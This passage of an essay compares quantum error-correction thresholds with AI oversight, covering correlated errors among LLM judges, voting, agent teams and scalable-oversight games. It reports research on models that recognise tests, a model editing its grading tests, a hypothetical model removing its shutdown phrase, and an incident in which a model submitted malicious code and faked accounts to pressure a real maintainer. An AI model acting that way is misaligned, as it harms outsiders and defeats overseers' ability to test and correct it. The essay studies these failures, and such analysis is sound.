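This is an error floor, like the one that rare bursts create on a quantum chip. Neither adding reviewers nor rejecting work after a single objection can bring the panel's miss rate below 5%. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each misses 10% in both columns. Making the common cause rarer does help. If it blinded the panel 1% of the time instead of 5%, and each reviewer still missed 10% overall, five reviewers would miss about 1.6%.

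### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

If the reviewers are AI models, the size of the common cause depends on how often different models go wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, which had 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

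Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

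Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so simple agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The researchers' measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}},$$

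where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. They compared 130 models, each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and $\kappa$ rose with accuracy. The two studies share a leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

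Later researchers have estimated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Adding judges to the panel never raises the number of effective independent votes above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, measured $\rho=0.36$ among 21 judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helps somewhat. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about 2.2 effective votes among nine judges.

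Panels vary in how much they improve on a single judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, while the one in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did not meaningfully beat the best. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models, the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

The correlation between two models' errors can also change greatly with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of less accurate models averaged 0.90. The two 2025 studies found the opposite trend, with more correlated errors among more accurate models. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was 0.74. Part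 of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

An average correlation is also a poor guide to how often an entire panel fails. In the five-reviewer example with a common cause, the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.47. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured almost the same average, 0.46, among 15 leading models. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all 15 would be wrong together on 0.11% of questions. In fact, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. On a harder set, they were all wrong on 3.0%, compared with a predicted 0.5%. The discrepancy remained when the comparison included only one model per company.

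Faulty answer keys could explain some of these cases. The rest set a measured minimum error rate for any voting method, because voting can't select an answer that nobody gave.

### Leaving it to someone else

The five-reviewer calculation also assumes that people or models check as carefully in a group as they do alone. Psychologists have long known that people often don't, and call this effect diffusion of responsibility. In an emergency, for example, each bystander leaves it to the others to act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in teams of AI agents.

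In one experiment, researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible on the test data. The researchers treated the single agent's compromise as the standard.

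With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task would have predicted how its teams did on the other task.

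To look for the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility may not fully explain why teams did worse.

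Adding review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who checked one another, and review by the manager, and in some versions told the reviewers to consider the whole system's safety. It worked better to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Together, these steps brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6. A similar combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.

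Adding reviewers can make oversight less reliable if each one becomes less careful. If working in a group raised each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 30%, a majority vote of five would miss 16% of faults even if their errors were independent, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer. Similarly, adding qubits to a quantum error-correcting code can make it less reliable if they make every gate more error-prone.

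### A million steps without an error

Voting among AI models can work extremely well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves ($2^{20}-1$). A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing.

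The team gave each move to fresh copies of the model and collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead. Suppose each copy is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

At one error per thousand moves, the chance of getting every move right is about 35% with a required lead of two votes ($k=2$) and 99.9% with a lead of three ($k=3$). The team used $k=3$ and completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs slightly more voting. Even at one error per ten moves, a lead of eight votes would give a better than 95% chance of solving the puzzle.

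The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move had one right answer, so a program could count matching votes. The prompt supplied a strategy for the whole puzzle, and an agent needed only the previous move and the positions of the disks to apply it. An ordinary program can calculate the right moves, so the team could measure the model's error rate on 10,000 of them in advance. The team ran that test twice, and the model never got the same move wrong in both runs.

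The model's errors on this puzzle were mostly random slips, so even copies of the same model made nearly independent errors. On exam questions, many errors seem to come from shared misconceptions, which asking again does little to correct.

Some errors were correlated even in the puzzle. Very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded them. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. One move took 18 votes to settle because several copies misread which disk was on top of a peg. If the model had been more likely to choose the wrong move than the right one, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win. One such move in a million would have ruined the solution.

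Oversight questions rarely divide so neatly. Nobody can list in advance every small step needed to decide whether a large software change is safe, and reviewers may give good answers that don't match word for word. The team has started on less rigid tasks by letting agents vote on how to divide up a problem as well as on its parts. In the team's tests, with enough votes, this system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time.

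### Overseeing a stronger system

The copies that voted on the puzzle were equally able, but an overseer may be weaker than the system it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how much this matters from four games in which one model tries to get past another. It rates the models with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, based on which model's answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points predicts that people will prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

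| Game | Overseer's estimated success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the result is no stronger than it appears. The games are simple, and the models tried to deceive only because their prompts told them to, so these figures do not predict how well real oversight would work.

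In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Each added step is another chance to fail, unlike an extra level of a quantum code, which makes errors rarer when the physical error rate is below the threshold. Nesting can help a weak model oversee a stronger one, but beyond some number of steps, adding more lowers the overall success rate.

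### What a threshold theorem for oversight would need

Nobody seems to have proved a threshold theorem for AI oversight. A useful one would start from an error rate that people can measure. Testers can plant known faults in an AI system's work and count how many the reviewers miss, but the result is informative only if real faults resemble the planted ones. Testers would also have to test reviewers in the teams where they will work, since agents may check less carefully in a team. The systems used in the test would have to be as capable as those the reviewers will oversee.

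The theorem would also need a limit on correlation, like the $p^k$ bound on joint faults in qubits. The 15 models that were all wrong on 3.3% of questions would meet such a limit only if $p^{15}$ were at least 0.033. That requires a $p$ of about 0.8, which is too high for voting to help.

A strict limit would take many tests to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a panel misses fewer than one fault in a million, testers would have to plant about three million faults and see the panel catch them all. Even then, the miss rate would be an average over the planted faults. If the AI under review learned which faults none of the five reviewers in the example ever see, it could make only those, and the panel would miss them all.

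Finally, oversight needs a way to detect faults without already knowing the right answer, as parity checks do for qubits. Disagreement among reviewers can reveal a fault, but reviewers who share a blind spot agree even when they are wrong. Disagreement also doesn't show who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models may account for part of that shortfall, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

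Checks of a different kind can catch errors that a panel of similar models misses. Running a program against tests, or checking a proof with a proof checker, doesn't depend on a language model's assessment. But these checks cover only the properties that someone has specified precisely.

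## Where does the comparison break down?

Quantum computing theorists had three advantages that alignment theorists lack. They built on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for half a century when Feynman proposed the machine. They could define a correct computation exactly, and no adversary was choosing the noise to defeat them.

### A tested theory underneath

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson said that progress in any science requires experiments or, failing that, a rigorous mathematical theory. He gave quantum computing as an example of a field that had progressed through theory. For years AI alignment seemed to him to have neither, so nothing outside the field could show researchers that they had gone wrong. He warned that people in that position may end up working on whatever their leaders call important.

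Aaronson repeated the argument to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023. He said that quantum computing had, in a certain sense, had a clear theory since Schrödinger wrote down his equation in 1926, but experiments on a scale that interested theorists had only just begun. Researchers in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, instead had enormous amounts of data and almost no theory to explain their success. The arrival of systems like GPT-3 drew Aaronson to alignment because people could try out safety measures on them and see whether they worked.

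By December 2025, Aaronson described progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He still wanted theory, because methods that happen to work might stop working on a superintelligent system. Alignment researchers therefore now have experiments, but they still have no equivalent of quantum mechanics, the physical theory on which quantum computing theorists based their results.

Quantum mechanics let Google's team predict the error-suppression factor Λ for a whole code from the failure rates of its parts, with an error of about 10%. Nobody seems able to do anything similar for a language model, such as calculating from its weights how often it will resist shutdown. A theorem about Markov decision processes is true of those processes, but no tested theory connects them to a language model.

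Still, the most troublesome premise about noise never came from quantum mechanics. Engineers used the theory to decide what to measure and how to apply the results, but it couldn't replace the measurements.

AI researchers have one large advantage in return. A neural network runs on ordinary computers, so they can read every number in it, save its state and rerun it from that point as often as they like. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state in this way. But researchers who can read a network's numbers may still not understand them. Aaronson points out that even deciding whether any input makes a network produce a particular output is NP-hard.

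### The case for starting early

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) defends theory about systems that nobody can build yet. It borrows the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of what known physical law allows future machines to do. The precedents it cites include the theory of spaceflight before Sputnik, Alan Turing's work on computers in the 1930s and quantum computing since the 1980s.

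Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example in AI is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A chess computer with enough power could play perfectly by working through every sequence of moves. AIXI similarly considers every action in every computable universe, gives simpler universes more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard rely on versions that need only finite computation.

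In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of the input that delivers their reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare these agents to the rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by human users would try to replace them with a mechanism that gave rewards more reliably. Hibbard also found that an agent could avoid the problem if it had some prior knowledge of its environment and judged outcomes by its own model of the world instead of a reward signal.

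This work has proved useful as a warning. Language models now sometimes edit the tests that grade their code, and some adjust their behaviour to what the grader seems to reward. But Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they stretch Drexler's definition, and doing so weakens the precedent. Rocket scientists and quantum theorists worked from laws that every future machine would have to obey, whereas no law requires a future AI to resemble AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also acknowledge that some experts doubted AIXI was a fruitful route to human-level AI. Early theory of this kind can help researchers identify which failures to look for, but it gives them little idea of how often those failures will occur.

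### An exact goal

The gates in a quantum program fix the probability of every possible output, so theorists can say precisely what counts as an error. The threshold theorem guarantees that a noisy machine will produce each output with close to that probability. A comparable theorem about alignment would need a definition of aligned behaviour.

A reader of Aaronson's blog asked in 2022 how computationally hard it is to align one agent with another. Aaronson answered that most of the difficulty lies in building a framework that defines the question, and that a proper answer would be "a subfield of CS". Another reader asked how an AI could align with human values when people disagree about them. Aaronson replied that working out what counts as good may be part of the problem.

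A definition can also be exact and still miss what people want. Aaronson imagines a model with a secret shutdown phrase, hidden by cryptography so that even the model could not find it by examining its weights. A theorem might guarantee that nobody can detect the phrase. But the model could wrap itself in a program that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor without the phrase. Its operators need a shutdown command that the model can't remove, and nobody has yet settled on a formal definition for such a command.

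The best reply is that many useful requirements are narrow enough to state exactly. For example, a tester can count how often a model keeps working after a verified request to stop. Even in quantum computing, an exact goal doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the result, since nobody can directly verify the largest samples from random quantum circuits. Formal results therefore seem most promising for narrow requirements, though a model could meet every listed requirement and still do harm in a way that nobody listed.

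### An opponent instead of noise

Radiation hits a quantum chip whether or not the chip is being tested, and it doesn't seek out the qubits that the code protects worst. Some threshold proofs allow an adversary to choose the errors, but only within set limits on their strength and location, whereas a real opponent can look for something the proof left out.

This has already happened in another branch of quantum information. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed quantum key distribution, a way for two people to agree on a secret key by sending single photons. The sender encodes each random bit using one of two settings, chosen at random, and the receiver also picks a setting at random for each measurement. They then announce their settings and keep only the bits where the settings matched.

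An eavesdropper can't copy the photons. If she measures each one and sends a replacement, she picks the wrong setting half the time, which makes the receiver's bit random. About a quarter of the bits that the sender and receiver keep will then be wrong. If they compare 100 of those bits in public, the chance of seeing no errors is $0.75^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{-13}$. Theorists later proved the method secure against every attack that quantum mechanics allows. One of the best-known proofs, by Shor and Preskill in 2000, uses quantum error-correcting codes.

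In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could learn the whole key on two commercial systems without raising the error rate. The security proofs remained valid, but they assumed ideal detectors that respond to single photons in a fixed way. Real detectors behave differently under bright light, and the researchers used this to control what the detectors in both systems recorded.

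Ordinary noise would almost never have exposed this flaw, because stray light in a fibre doesn't arrive in the pattern the attack needs. An engineer who tested the system only against natural disturbances could reasonably have called the idealization harmless, even though it left the users with no secrecy against an attacker.

Manufacturers tried to protect the existing detectors, but in 2016 Anqi Huang and colleagues found that a modified attack got past one of these countermeasures. Theorists had already found a better solution. In protocols proposed in 2012, both users send photons to a station between them, which measures each pair jointly and announces the result. The users can then work out how their bits are related, but the result doesn't reveal the bits themselves, so the proof holds even if the eavesdropper owns the detectors.

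Those protocols still assume that the users' light sources work as described. Device-independent protocols drop most of that assumption too, by testing the entanglement between the two ends directly. In 2022 a team led from Oxford used one to produce a key of about 96,000 bits between two trapped ions a few metres apart. This took roughly eight hours, a rate of about three bits a second. The users must still assume that quantum mechanics is correct, that their choices are random and that no secret information leaks from their laboratories.

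AI training can create an opponent of this kind without anyone intending it. In Google DeepMind's experiment without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge, which the theory of debate doesn't cover. Key distribution offers some encouragement, because theorists removed the vulnerable premise altogether. But they had a great advantage because quantum mechanics limits what any eavesdropper can do. Alignment theorists have no comparable limit on what an AI system might try.

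### Models that recognize tests

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise when the model attacked people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

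During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress, so they edited that summary and let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model attacked in every run they observed, although when asked separately it usually stated that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

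In this experiment, the researchers could return to the same moment repeatedly and change one thing at a time, which physicists can't do. The experiment also revealed that the model's behaviour may depend on how the model interprets the test, a problem physicists don't have.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had realized the exercises were simulated.

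| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

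Recognition can also bias results the other way. A model that thinks everyone in the exercise is simulated may attack more freely than it would in the real world, which could have inflated GPT-6 Astra's 32%. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is worse. They also can't dismiss an attack just because the model thought it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 reasoned that way while attacking real people.

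OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the less expected direction. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted them substantially in the other. The results seem to have depended more on how the models interpreted the test's purpose than on whether they recognized it as a test.

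A smaller experiment fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line may have had an effect where Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement of a test did not because it also hints at the objective. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

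Like American models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them, according to Neo Research findings reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Researchers can measure how recognising a test affects a model by changing what it believes about the test and recording how its behaviour shifts. But they can't observe the belief directly, so they rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify either. AISI has also concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such environments don't rely on an assumption about the model, much as the newer key-distribution protocols don't rely on one about the detectors.

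### From small systems to large ones

Engineers can learn a great deal about noise from a few qubits because a larger chip contains more of the same devices, and most of their disturbances are local. Small tests can still miss problems, as they did with the radiation bursts and the rarer kind of leakage. Google's engineers found both by designing small experiments that magnified rare errors.

A larger AI model is not made of many copies of a smaller one, and it may learn strategies that the smaller one never had. Aaronson nevertheless expects dangerous abilities to appear gradually. He told Filan that before any AI plots a single decisive move, there should be AIs that try to deceive people and do it badly. In his example, someone asked a GPT model for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model wrote the program but named the incriminating condition "not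 five". Aaronson agreed that the problem would sound impossible if the ability to deceive arrived all at once.

The 2026 results partly support him. Among OpenAI's models, attempts to deliver malicious code rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three versions, so there was some warning. But the 0% was less reassuring than it looked, because when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and most of the newer Anthropic models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

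A low attack rate in a weaker model may therefore reflect a lack of skill. Suppose a model is willing to attack in half of all runs but has the skill to reach the last stage in only 2% of those. Testers would see attacks in 1% of runs. If an equally willing successor could do so in 60% of those runs, the measured rate would rise to 30%.

Rates of misbehavior can also fall abruptly between versions. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1, so a result for one version doesn't reliably predict the next version's behavior. peralice wrote about models' failure to stop cheating in obvious tests, and Fable 5.2 became an exception four days later.

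Small models could still help test theories about causes. If more varied training makes them more reward-seeking, as the toy models predict, researchers could check whether the same is true of larger models.

### When proofs become cheap

Quantum computing theorists took 16 years to get from the first threshold theorems to Preskill's 2012 condition on correlated noise. Alignment theorists may not need that long for similar work, because AI now settles major open problems in mathematics, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture, which readers discussed under Aaronson's July 2026 blog post, is a 1939 question about when one polynomial map can undo another. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, with polynomials of degree seven, that a person can check by hand.

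Suppose a theorem about oversight has ten candidate premises. An AI prover could try to find out which of the 1,024 possible combinations are enough to prove it. Researchers would then know which premises they could drop and which they most needed to measure. With a proof checker, they wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs.

When proofs take little work, it also becomes easier to produce a reassuring theorem. Kalai openly looked for a noise model that would make fault tolerance fail. Someone who wanted to show that an AI system was safe could similarly have a prover search for premises that imply it is, and every resulting proof could be valid. Readers will need to ask how the premises were chosen, especially if an AI chose them.

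Choosing a good formal question can itself take a research paper. Christiano asked whether, when a neural network never produces a certain bad output, there is always a short proof that distinguishes it from a random network. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out for which random networks this question makes sense, but they have not answered it. With some common designs, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so the comparison is usually impossible and occasionally trivial. For networks that are far wider than they are deep, they proved that different inputs give nearly unrelated outputs only if the function each artificial neuron applies averages zero on normally distributed inputs. A popular function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition because its average is positive, but subtracting the right constant from it makes the average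 zero.

Testing a premise empirically can take longer than working out its consequences. An AI may quickly derive what follows if debaters cannot exploit a human judge's biases, but Liu and colleagues had to recruit hundreds of people to test whether debaters can.
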